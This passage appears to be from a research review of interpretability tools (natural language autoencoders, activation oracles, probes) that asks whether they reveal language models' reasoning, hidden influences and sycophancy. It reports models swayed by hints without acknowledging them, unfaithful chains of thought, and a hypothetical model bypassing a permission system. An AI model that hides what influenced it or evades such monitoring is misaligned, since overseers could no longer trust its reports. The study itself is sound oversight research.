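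The difference between correct and wrong outputs is harder to interpret. The verbalizer might recover the problem and solve it itself, which would make it match the model only when the model is right. But a model that gets a problem wrong may also be guessing, with no settled answer for a verbalizer to find. The NLA reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through each network. In a tentative check, simple probes on Gemma's last layer correctly predicted the first token of its output about 80 percent of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35 percent of the time.

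Sometimes a verbalization mentioned the correct answer when the model went on to give a wrong one. This happened in 24 percent of Gemma's errors on the easy problems and 10 percent of Llama's. In 4 percent of Llama's errors, the verbalization seemed to express some confidence in the correct answer. The verbalizer could have solved these problems itself, so an auditor can't conclude from the mentions alone that the model's internal states contained the correct answer.

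The strongest example of visible reasoning came from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's verbalization included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the final answer 2, along with some stray numbers such as 1.5. More often the steps were incomplete. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the verbalization included the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20, but neither intermediate value. Gemma may have used the formula to calculate the answer, or it may have recalled both.

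The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. When it received activations from the text of the problem, it wrote fluent solutions that reached the right answer, seemingly just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. Those solutions can't have described the target model's reasoning. When the researchers withheld the problem's activations, the oracle sometimes solved a different problem. One problem was to find how many teams of at most eight are needed for 128 students. The target model correctly answered 16, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into four groups. The graders gave the oracle's description top marks for coherence, apparently because none of them had reasoned before grading.

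Even when graders reason, they judge steps less reliably than answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.985 on whether a verbalization predicted the output, 0.594 on intermediate values, and 0.517 on mistakes. The graders also knew the model's answer, which affected their reading. When the researchers told them that the model had answered correctly on problems it had got wrong, they became more willing to say that the same verbalizations pointed to the correct answer.

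It is also unclear how much numerical detail these verbalizations can carry. The researchers varied the price in a question about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three NLAs, the average activation across the variants approximated each original activation better than the one reconstructed from its verbalization. Gemma's NLA did respond to the price, but its errors were larger than the differences the price made to the activations.

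*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar weakness in one released NLA, using the reconstructor to compare descriptions. The NLA's own description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Compared with descriptions in which one claim had been falsified, it scored higher only 60.2 percent of the time in a sample of 35 (standard error 6.7 points). The falsified claims were about the text, but a step in a calculation is also a single detail, and an NLA could plausibly get the kind of problem right and the step wrong.

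### Naming a plausible technique

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B answers 4,913 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, without writing out its working. The NLA reads the activation at the colon of the final "Answer:" and produces five verbalizations. Claude Opus 4.8 then sees the problem, one verbalization, Qwen3-8B's answer and the correct answer, and judges whether the verbalization mentions a technique that Qwen3-8B could plausibly have used, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. The verbalization does not have to give a full line of reasoning.

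A problem counts as a success if any of the five verbalizations passes, which is a generous rule. If each verbalization independently had a 10 percent chance of naming a suitable technique by luck, 41 percent of problems would pass. At 20 percent, 67 percent would. The rule is better for comparing NLAs than for estimating how often an auditor can trust one verbalization.

A plausible description can also be false. A verbalizer that detects a quadratic equation can mention Vieta's formula because textbooks do, even if the model found the roots by trial. The judge will pass this description because it is given only the problem and the answer, and the formula fits both.

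Averaged over 12 training runs, scores on this test rose sharply over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the technique is in the activation but does little to help rebuild it, so longer training replaces it with details that help more. They may be right, but the test can't distinguish an NLA that has stopped reporting real steps from one that has stopped adding plausible guesses, which would be an improvement.

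### Many routes to one answer

In both maths tests, a verbalization can agree with the model's answer without describing how the model reached it, and better judges would not fix this. Suppose a model multiplies 18 by 12 and answers 216. It could have added 180 and 36, subtracted 24 from 240, or remembered the product. A verbalization that mentions 180 and 36 would agree with the answer, but so would one that mentions 240 and 24.

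Bayes' rule shows how much the answer b should change a reader's confidence in a step s:

odds of s after seeing b = odds of s before × P(b given s) / P(b given not s)

A correct answer is weak evidence for one sound method over another, because any sound method leads to it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model did or didn't add 180 and 36. If adding them gives 216 on 90 percent of attempts and the alternatives give it on 85 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Seeing 216 then raises the reader's confidence that the model added them from 50 to 51 percent.

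A wrong answer can be much more informative than a correct one. Suppose the verbalization says that the model added 180 and 26, and the model answers 206. The reader might have given this slip only a 5 percent chance beforehand. If the model answers 206 on 90 percent of attempts when it makes the slip and on 1 percent when it doesn't, the reader's confidence that it made the slip rises to 83 percent. This holds only if the verbalizer did not work backwards, recovering both the problem and the coming answer and then inventing a slip to connect them.

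In the June experiment, one verbalization seems to explain a very odd answer. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The verbalization described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime" and mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561.

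However, Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the answer alone. When the researchers gave Gemma the problem and the answer and asked it to make up verbalizations, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael. Among Gemma's 763 wrong outputs, only two verbalizations identified a mistake that explained the output with reasonable confidence.

The researchers then tried to remove the mistake. They edited the verbalization to describe the right problem and steered Gemma with the difference between the two reconstructions, and Gemma answered 6. Across 65 promising problems, this method corrected 11 answers. Steering with vectors from other problems in the set corrected 10, so most of the corrections probably came from disturbing the activation, regardless of which mistake the verbalization had named.

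## Can a verbalization tell what swayed the model's choice?

Rerunning a model with part of the prompt removed can show whether that part affected its answer, which the answer alone can't show. Researchers have used such reruns to test whether verbalizers can identify what influenced a model. The verbalizations often mention both the influence and the choice, but so far they have added almost nothing to what a careful reader can work out from the transcript about whether the influence changed the choice.

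### A claim about a run that did not happen

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model answers B. It may have followed the professor, or it might have answered B anyway, and the transcript can be the same in both cases. Saying that the hint swayed the model means that the model would have answered differently without it, which is a claim about a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur.

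Researchers can make it occur by deleting the hint and rerunning the model, as in the example of the two used cars:

effect of the hint = P(B with the hint) − P(B without the hint)

If the model answers B on 90 percent of runs with the hint and 20 percent without it, the hint swayed the model. If it still answers B on 85 percent of runs without the hint, it would nearly always have answered B anyway. For most claims about a natural state, later behavior is only indirect evidence. But the claim that the hint swayed the model is about behavior, so rerunning the model without the hint shows whether the claim is true, apart from sampling noise and any side effects of removing the hint.

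Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to models' own explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using a test they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation misled the reader about the model. Explanations from GPT-4 and other models often led to wrong expectations, and the plausible-sounding ones were no more reliable than the rest.

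### The hint-influence test

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing use reruns to test whether an NLA can show why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B reads 31 MMLU questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30, which gives the model good reason to follow it, and a wrong option in the last. They keep the cases where the model gets the last question wrong. The square causes only some of these errors, since the model would have made the rest without it.

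To find out which, they have the model answer the last question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. An item counts as influenced if the model picks the marked option with the square and the correct option without it. It counts as not influenced if the model gives the same wrong answer either way. They drop an item unless the model gives the same answer in at least four of the five samples, both with and without the square. The four-of-five threshold is fairly loose, since an answer the model gives half the time will appear in at least four of five samples about 19 percent of the time. But requiring items to meet it in both conditions makes a wrong label less likely.

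The final set has 438 items of each type, matched on question difficulty. Without the matching, a judge could do well by recognizing hard questions, which the model tends to get wrong unaided. The NLA verbalizes the activation at the last black square. The judge described earlier, given 48 labeled examples, then estimates the probability that the square influenced the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing plot the resulting AUROC without stating its value. It rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and did not improve over the next 400. They also tried giving the NLA activations from 28 layers, adding a summary of earlier positions, and rewarding accurate claims. Scores on most of their other tests improved substantially, but this AUROC did not.

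The position of the activation may limit the score. A language model processes text from left to right, so if the square marks option B, the activation there can't reflect options C and D. At that point, the model may not yet have computed whether to follow the square. The new recipes added other layers and earlier positions, but no positions after the square.

The judge may also have a shortcut. For an item to count as not influenced, the model must give the same wrong answer with and without the square, but that answer need not be the marked option. When the model picks a different option, it plainly ignored the square. A verbalizer could help the judge identify such items just by indicating which option the model favored, without any information about what the model would have done otherwise.

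An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar but measures something else. Their transcripts contain about 30 questions in which the square marks either the correct option every time or a wrong option every time, and the NLA has to reveal which. This pattern is in the text, so a capable model could find it by reading the questions. Success on the test is therefore little evidence that an NLA can detect that the square changed an answer.

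### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

Marked exam questions are a narrow setting, with one known hint and one possible effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds a wider range of cases, including the misread randomNum function described earlier. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior, and writes a yes/no question that defines it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers that question for every response, so the definition stays the same throughout the investigation.

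Opus 4.6 then investigates by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measuring the effect of each edit. Each investigation supplies up to two edits that changed the behavior and two that did not. The edits that had no effect provide plausible false claims, because they had looked promising enough to try. After filtering and balancing, the test set contained 1,294 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B.

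Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether each edit would change the behavior, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool. It could ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, get NLA verbalizations for up to 32 tokens per call, or see the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at each of up to 32 tokens. The researchers repeated the Gemma experiment with two other predictors. The AUROCs were:

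| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped Gemini do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two made it considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with or without written reasoning, and on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Varying the number of calls and tokens didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

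The tools did influence the predictor, Opus 4.8, in at least one case. Gemma had explained an odd piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The code was actually an artifact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program. Opus 4.8 had to predict whether Gemma would still give its wrong explanation if all signs of the decompiler were removed from the prompt. From the transcript, Opus 4.8 thought the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. But the verbalizations repeatedly mentioned preventing optimization and never mentioned a decompiler, which suggested that Gemma was relying on a memorized association. Opus 4.8 correctly changed its prediction to say that Gemma would still give the wrong explanation.

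Other verbalizations misled Opus 4.8. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default value in the description of a different tool. The verbalizations described a list of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus 4.8 became more confident that changing the default would have no effect. But when the default was changed, Gemma stopped looking up "xqc". Opus 4.8 had leaned slightly towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

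Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for a more general reason in the NLA's output. The verbalizations almost always described the part of the prompt that the edit changed, and almost always described the behavior, but rarely connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the predictor received an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6 percent. When the researchers searched the verbalizations of every token in the transcript, the figure rose to only 1.2 percent.

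Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one for 47 percent of the edits that mattered, but also for 30 percent of those that didn't. Alone, the clues predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they probably repeated patterns already in the transcript.

The missing connection also led the predictor to wrongly dismiss edits that mattered. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the change was towards "no effect" in more than 80 percent of cases. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't. When the verbalizations didn't mention a cause, the predictor seems to have taken that as evidence that there was none. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with an NLA that almost never states causes, since it will leave out real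 ones too.

These tools had all helped investigators before, usually with models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave oddly. In the Taboo test, the investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. That strategy fails when the cause is an ordinary phrase in the prompt, because a verbalization that mentions the phrase only repeats the text. The investigator needs to find the link between the phrase and the behavior.

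A verbalizer might still suggest causes even if it can't confirm them. To test this, the researchers went back to four published NLA case studies, including the rigged calculator and the replies in the wrong language. They described each behavior without stating its cause and asked two older Claude models for five possible explanations, ten times each. Both models put the cause of the calculator behavior first every time. For the language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in three of ten. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, the results weaken the argument that these explanations required access to activations.

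### Pressure, answer and effect

An auditor might want to know which way a user pressured the model, what the model answered, and whether the pressure changed that answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood scored these three separately for two public NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

Most of the questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Sood used only questions of opinion, since a model that changes its answer to a factual question may be correcting a mistake. Sood ran each question once as written and once with added pressure. The pressure was an invented person's stated preference, a claim that most people in a survey chose a certain option, or four example questions all answered with the same letter. A trial counted as swayed if the answer changed to the option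 that the pressure favored. The NLA verbalized the last token of the prompt that included the pressure. Sood then trained a simple classifier to recover each fact from the words of the verbalization, and tested it only on questions left out of its training.

The classifier recovered the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.922 in the cases with enough data. For whether the pressure had swayed the model, its AUROC was only 0.577 to 0.601, compared with about 0.5 when Sood shuffled the outcomes. The model's answer alone predicted this about as well as the verbalization did. When the pressure came from an invented person's preference, the answer scored 0.616 and the verbalization 0.601. When it came from the survey claim, they scored 0.579 and 0.577.

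Scores were much higher, at 0.829 to 0.920, on a separate dataset in which users state an opinion before asking a question. But that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, many of its prompts share wording, and both models followed the user's opinion in 47 percent of trials. Sood attributes the higher scores to the dataset being easier, which seems likely.

Sood also trained a probe on the same activations to predict whether the model was swayed. Its AUROC was 0.859 for the survey claim and 0.683 for the invented person, both higher than the verbalizations achieved. Sood concludes that the activations contained the information and that the NLAs left it out.

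That conclusion may be too strong because of how Sood defines swaying. A trial counts as swayed only if the model chooses the option that the pressure favored. Anyone who sees that the model chose another option therefore knows that the trial was not swayed, even if they don't know what the model would have chosen without the pressure.

This could account for much of the probe's score. Suppose every question has four options and the pressure favors each of them equally often. The model would then have chosen the favored option anyway in 25 percent of trials. The survey claim swayed the Qwen model in 23 percent, which leaves 52 percent in which it chose a different option, if the pressure never drove it away from an answer it already preferred. Ranking the trials only by whether the answer matched the pressure would give:

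AUROC = (52 + 25/2) / 77 ≈ 0.84

The probe's 0.859 is barely higher. Sood's classifier adds up the evidence from separate words and word pairs, so it would have had difficulty detecting a match between the option the pressure favored and the one the model chose. For example, the facts that the pressure favored C and that the model chose C are useful only together. A person reading the verbalization might easily combine them, so 0.577 may understate how much information the verbalization contains.

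A language model judge might also have made the comparison, but Sood abandoned it after it failed a control. Sood gave the judge pairs of verbalizations, one from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial, and planted an unusual word in every swayed one. The judge picked the swayed verbalization 43.0 percent of the time for the Qwen model and 70.5 percent for the Gemma model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The control is harsh because a judge that has seen no labeled examples can notice a strange word without knowing which outcome it indicates. The judge in the hint-influence test sees labeled examples, so it has a better chance of learning which outcome such a word indicates.

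### Two scores for detecting sycophancy

In this research, sycophancy means a model agreeing with a user because of the user's stated view. Two groups have tested whether activation oracles can detect it, with results that look very different. Both used Scruples, a dataset of personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

Jakkli and colleagues used the prompts described earlier, in which a hint about the user's preference reliably changes Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. They gave the oracle activations from different parts of the transcript and asked it questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" They found little signal at most positions. When given activations from the model's whole turn, the oracle separated transcripts with the hint from those without it at an AUROC of 0.60.

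Bauer and colleagues built their own task from Scruples. On this test, mentioned earlier, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, which they attribute to its tendency to answer "No". To see how this can happen, suppose the oracle's internal score for "Yes" is 0.4 on every sycophantic response and 0.2 on every other response. If it answers "Yes" only when the score is above 0.5, it will always answer "No", and its accuracy on a balanced test will be 50 percent. Its AUROC will still be 1, because every sycophantic response scores higher than every non-sycophantic one.

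Bauer and colleagues suggest that this bias largely explains the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported. But the 0.60 figure was already an AUROC, so the bias can't explain the gap on its own. The bias could contribute if Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUROC from the oracle's yes/no answers, because an oracle that nearly always answers "No" would then score near 0.5.

The size of the test may matter more. If the 0.60 also comes from only 20 prompts, its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which includes 0.83. The target models may also differ, since the main results on Bauer and colleagues' benchmark are for Qwen3-8B. The two groups may also have chosen different transcripts for comparison. Bauer and colleagues describe their task in a single sentence, which doesn't specify whether the non-sycophantic responses also follow a stated opinion.

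This last point affects what a high score would mean, because an oracle could get a perfect score on the test by Jakkli and colleagues just by detecting the hint. The same is true of their test of predicting the answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a stricter Scruples test, though they used it to study models' predictions about themselves, not verbalizers. In every transcript, the user states an opinion and the model agrees with it. The opinion changed the model's verdict in half of the 300 cases, and in the other half the model would have given the same verdict without it. Knowing that the user stated an opinion and that the model agreed therefore doesn't help identify the cases where the opinion changed the verdict.

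Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the transcripts of Qwen3-8B, identified 67 percent of the swayed cases and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the others. A verbalizer would have to improve on those figures to be useful here. When the researchers asked each model whether removing the opinion would change its own verdict, Qwen3-8B always answered "Yes" and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "No". Each was right in exactly half of its cases. Bauer and colleagues found the same problem with accuracy, but the bias can favor either answer.

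### Missing from the activations, or missing from the description?

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals, in which case NLAs may already be reporting what little there is. This is plausible, because a model answering a prompt with a hint doesn't have to work out what it would have answered without the hint. If it never works that out, a verbalizer can't read it from the activations.

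The failures of better NLA recipes and of three different tools in the CHIVE test fit this explanation. So does a further experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its own behavior, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen. If Qwen's internal states contained usable information about its counterfactual behavior, Qwen should have predicted that behavior better than Llama. Llama did just as well, and the result was the same when the two models swapped roles. But Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage in self-prediction with the same two models on planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that more varied tasks may need more training before an advantage appears.

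Activations might still contain information that helps a reader infer what the model would have answered without the hint. For example, a model that answers B because of a hint may also represent strong evidence for C. If a verbalization mentioned this evidence, a reader would have some reason to think that the hint had changed the answer.

Whether a verbalizer can report the model's leaning before it was influenced may depend on the order of the prompt. In the stricter Scruples test, the story comes before the user's opinion. The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the story are the same whether or not the opinion follows. If the model already leans towards a verdict at that point, a verbalizer could report that leaning, and an auditor could compare it with the final answer. In the hint-influence test, the model learns to rely on the square from the 30 questions before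 the last one. Activations from that run therefore can't show how the model would approach the last question without the earlier ones.

It is also possible that the activations contain the information but verbalizers don't report it. An NLA is rewarded for verbalizations that help the reconstructor, and whether a hint changed an answer may be too small a detail to help much. To test this, Sood added a sentence to 200 verbalizations for each NLA, stating either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it had not. True sentences improved the reconstruction no more than false ones, and the reconstruction was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence of similar length.

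Sood takes this as a sign that training never rewarded NLAs for reporting the effect of an influence. The result fits that view, but it would also appear if the activations lacked the information, or if the reconstructor had rarely seen such sentences in training and had not learned to use them. The experiment therefore can't establish Sood's suggestion that an NLA trained on the same objective could never report the effect.

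The activation oracle's training tasks didn't cover what would have happened after an edit either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues propose training existing tools on their data, which pairs real behavior with the measured effects of edits. If a verbalizer trained this way beat the text-only baseline, that would be good evidence that the activations had contained useful information all along.

A probe could test this with fewer resources if the model agreed with the hint in every test case, as in the stricter Scruples set. The probe would then have to separate agreement that the hint caused from agreement that would have happened anyway, and do so better than a strong reader of the text. Neither existing probe meets that standard. Sood's could use the match between pressure and answer, and one by Jakkli and colleagues scored 0.77 on its own training data. The published results fit either explanation,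 though nothing yet clearly shows that activations hold more information about counterfactuals than a good reader can infer from the transcript.

This matters for audits because descriptions of a model's beliefs often imply that it would have acted differently with different beliefs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. The finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They note that their own test cases were mostly simpler, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and that more sophisticated behavior may have clearer internal representations. Even so, they would treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and ideally confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues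 did this in a toy case. They edited a verbalization about rewards and used it to steer Claude Opus 4.6, which changed whether the model gave an odd or an even number.

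## Can the model's written reasoning serve as the answer key?

A model's chain of thought can often confirm a description of what the model was unsure about while working on a problem, whereas its answer can confirm only which number it was going to give. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. It had just concluded that there were 20 and was about to reconsider whether the frying had lasted three minutes or four. What the model wrote next was enough to show that the activation oracle's account of the problem at that point was very wrong.

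Written reasoning is also plentiful, and nobody has to label it. But it is a fair answer key only for reasoning the model can't do without writing it down. It is much less reliable as a record of what influenced the model or how sure it was.

### Why is the model about to backtrack?

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop, write "Wait", and recheck or abandon what they have just written. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could explain this backtracking in advance. They generated 2,000 chains of thought from Qwen3-32B on arithmetic problems, used a language model to flag where it backtracked, and kept the cases where the preceding text did not make it obvious that it was about to do so. In one case, the oracle received only the activations for "-4006." and had to explain why the model was about to backtrack.

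The researchers asked three questions at each turning point and tried three sets of tokens: the five before the turn, the word "Wait" with the full stop before it, and both together. About 10 percent of the oracle's replies were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5 percent, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points.

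Jakkli and colleagues also tested a language model on 181 cases. Given only the text of the selected tokens, it got none right. Given the user's prompt as well, it got 51 right, or 28 percent. They conclude that the oracle beat both baselines, but that nearby text explains a meaningful part of its success. If the oracle had already answered all 181 cases correctly, the comparison exaggerates its lead, because it leaves out any case that the oracle got wrong and the text-only model would have got right.

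The oracle appeared to do better when it chose among four descriptions of the coming shift. It scored 66 percent on 15 questions, while a language model that saw only ". Wait" or "? Wait" scored 47 percent, a difference of about three questions. The language model got about seven right and random guessing would get about four, so the options themselves probably contained clues to the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that, in a follow-up with edited reasoning, the oracle's correct answers mostly restated nearby keywords.

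Bauer and colleagues argue that such tests give the oracle too few activations, because the reasons for a turn can be spread over tens of tokens. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's replies averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. The oracle needed about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher than Qwen3-8B.

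The short windows may therefore have lowered the oracle's score in the earlier test. Still, 2.10 out of 5 is low, and Qwen3-8B is a fairly weak baseline. A longer window also gives the oracle more text to recover, so the improvement doesn't show that the oracle was reading deeper states.

A model's activations just before it writes "wait" seem to carry some information about the kind of reasoning that follows. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found a small set of features, active at that point, that make the word more or less likely. Intervening on these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling facts or double-checking.

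The activations before a model backtracks may not yet contain the particular reason it then writes. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models how confident they were after each proposed answer and used the replies to derive a direction in the activations that separates high confidence from low. Steering along this direction changed the probability of backtracking about as effectively as steering along one derived from examples of backtracking.

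A model could start to backtrack in its reasoning because its confidence is low, and find the specific mistake only while writing the next sentence. A perfect verbalizer would then report a general doubt, and a judge comparing that report with the next sentence would mark it as vague. Researchers could look for such cases by generating many continuations from the same point. If the model gives a different reason each time, it probably had not settled on one.

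### Training on reasoning the oracle has not seen

Bauer and colleagues also use later reasoning to train oracles. As described earlier, they give the oracle the activations from the first part of a chain of thought and ask it about the second part. They used these questions to replace the LatentQA dataset, which they blame for some of the vagueness and guessing. LatentQA's answers were often hard to retrieve from the activations, and its questions were about the user's prompt instead of the model's own reasoning.

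This replacement produced the largest single gain on AObench. A separate change kept LatentQA but took the nearby-words task from the target model's own chains of thought instead of web text, and it raised the score less than half as much. All the changes together raised the chance-adjusted score for specific replies from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucinations became more common at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark as false.

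The method depends on how well the model that writes the questions guesses what the target model's activations contain. Suppose the question writer splits the target model's reasoning at a point where the target model is still undecided between two approaches, and the target model then happens to choose algebra. If the training answer is "algebra", the oracle learns to report a decision that the target model had not yet made.

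Bauer and colleagues tried the stricter control mentioned earlier, in which a copy of the target model receives the preceding text instead of activations. The copy performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran this test only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They also tried to improve the oracle by rewarding good open-ended replies, but struggled to get a language model to tell good replies from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric.

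### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces much of this research to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts could sway a model without the model mentioning the bias in its reasoning. A biased prompt might, for example, attribute an answer to an expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

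Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, acknowledgment was lowest for consistency hints (35.5 percent) and sycophancy hints (53.9 percent).

Suppose a verbalizer always names the hint that changed an answer. If researchers graded it against the written reasoning, it would score 25 percent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 90 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, even though it is equally accurate on both. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a verbalizer that never mentioned hints would agree with the reasoning three times as often as the accurate one.

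The acknowledgment rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the model relied on it, since a model can mention a professor's opinion and then work out the answer for itself.

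Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary benchmarks and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For instance, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse.

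Some omissions may occur because no single chain of thought includes everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling many chains for the same question and measuring how the rate of acknowledging the hint grows with the number of samples. When the hint was attributed to a professor, Gemma-3-4B's rate came close to 0.9 with 16 samples, though two other models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was given through black squares or metadata, extra samples made little difference.

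Pooling several chains would thus give researchers an answer key that is more complete for some influences, but also more lenient. If every chain independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, about 90 percent of questions would have at least one mention among 16 chains. The pooled result shows that the model sometimes writes about the hint, but not that the hint affected a particular run.

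A model's written output can omit something that influenced its answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Verbalizations did mention the reward, and the change in the model's behavior supports them even though its text does not. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites this weakness of written reasoning as a reason to label the influence of hints by rerunning the model instead.

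### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They do not mean that the model is being deceptive.

They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the activations so far, by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer, and by having another language model, the monitor, read the written reasoning.

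The probe averaged 88 percent accuracy across all positions in the MMLU reasoning, so it could often predict the final answer well before the end. For each dataset, the researchers compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means both improved at about the same rate, while a large difference means the monitor was still improving when the probe could already predict the answer.

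| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave B, DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer, more than 90 percent probability before the reasoning began. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. This early reasoning would seem to contradict a verbalizer's report that the model had settled on B and confirm a report that it was weighing the options, so a judge relying on the written text would probably prefer the wrong report.

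On a question about Python, by contrast, the written reasoning would have been a good answer key. The model first favored B, then wrote at step 38 that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction moved to C at about the same time.

In both cases, the probe combined activations from many tokens. Linear probes that read a single token reached at most 32 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A verbalizer that reads one activation may therefore miss an answer the model has already reached.

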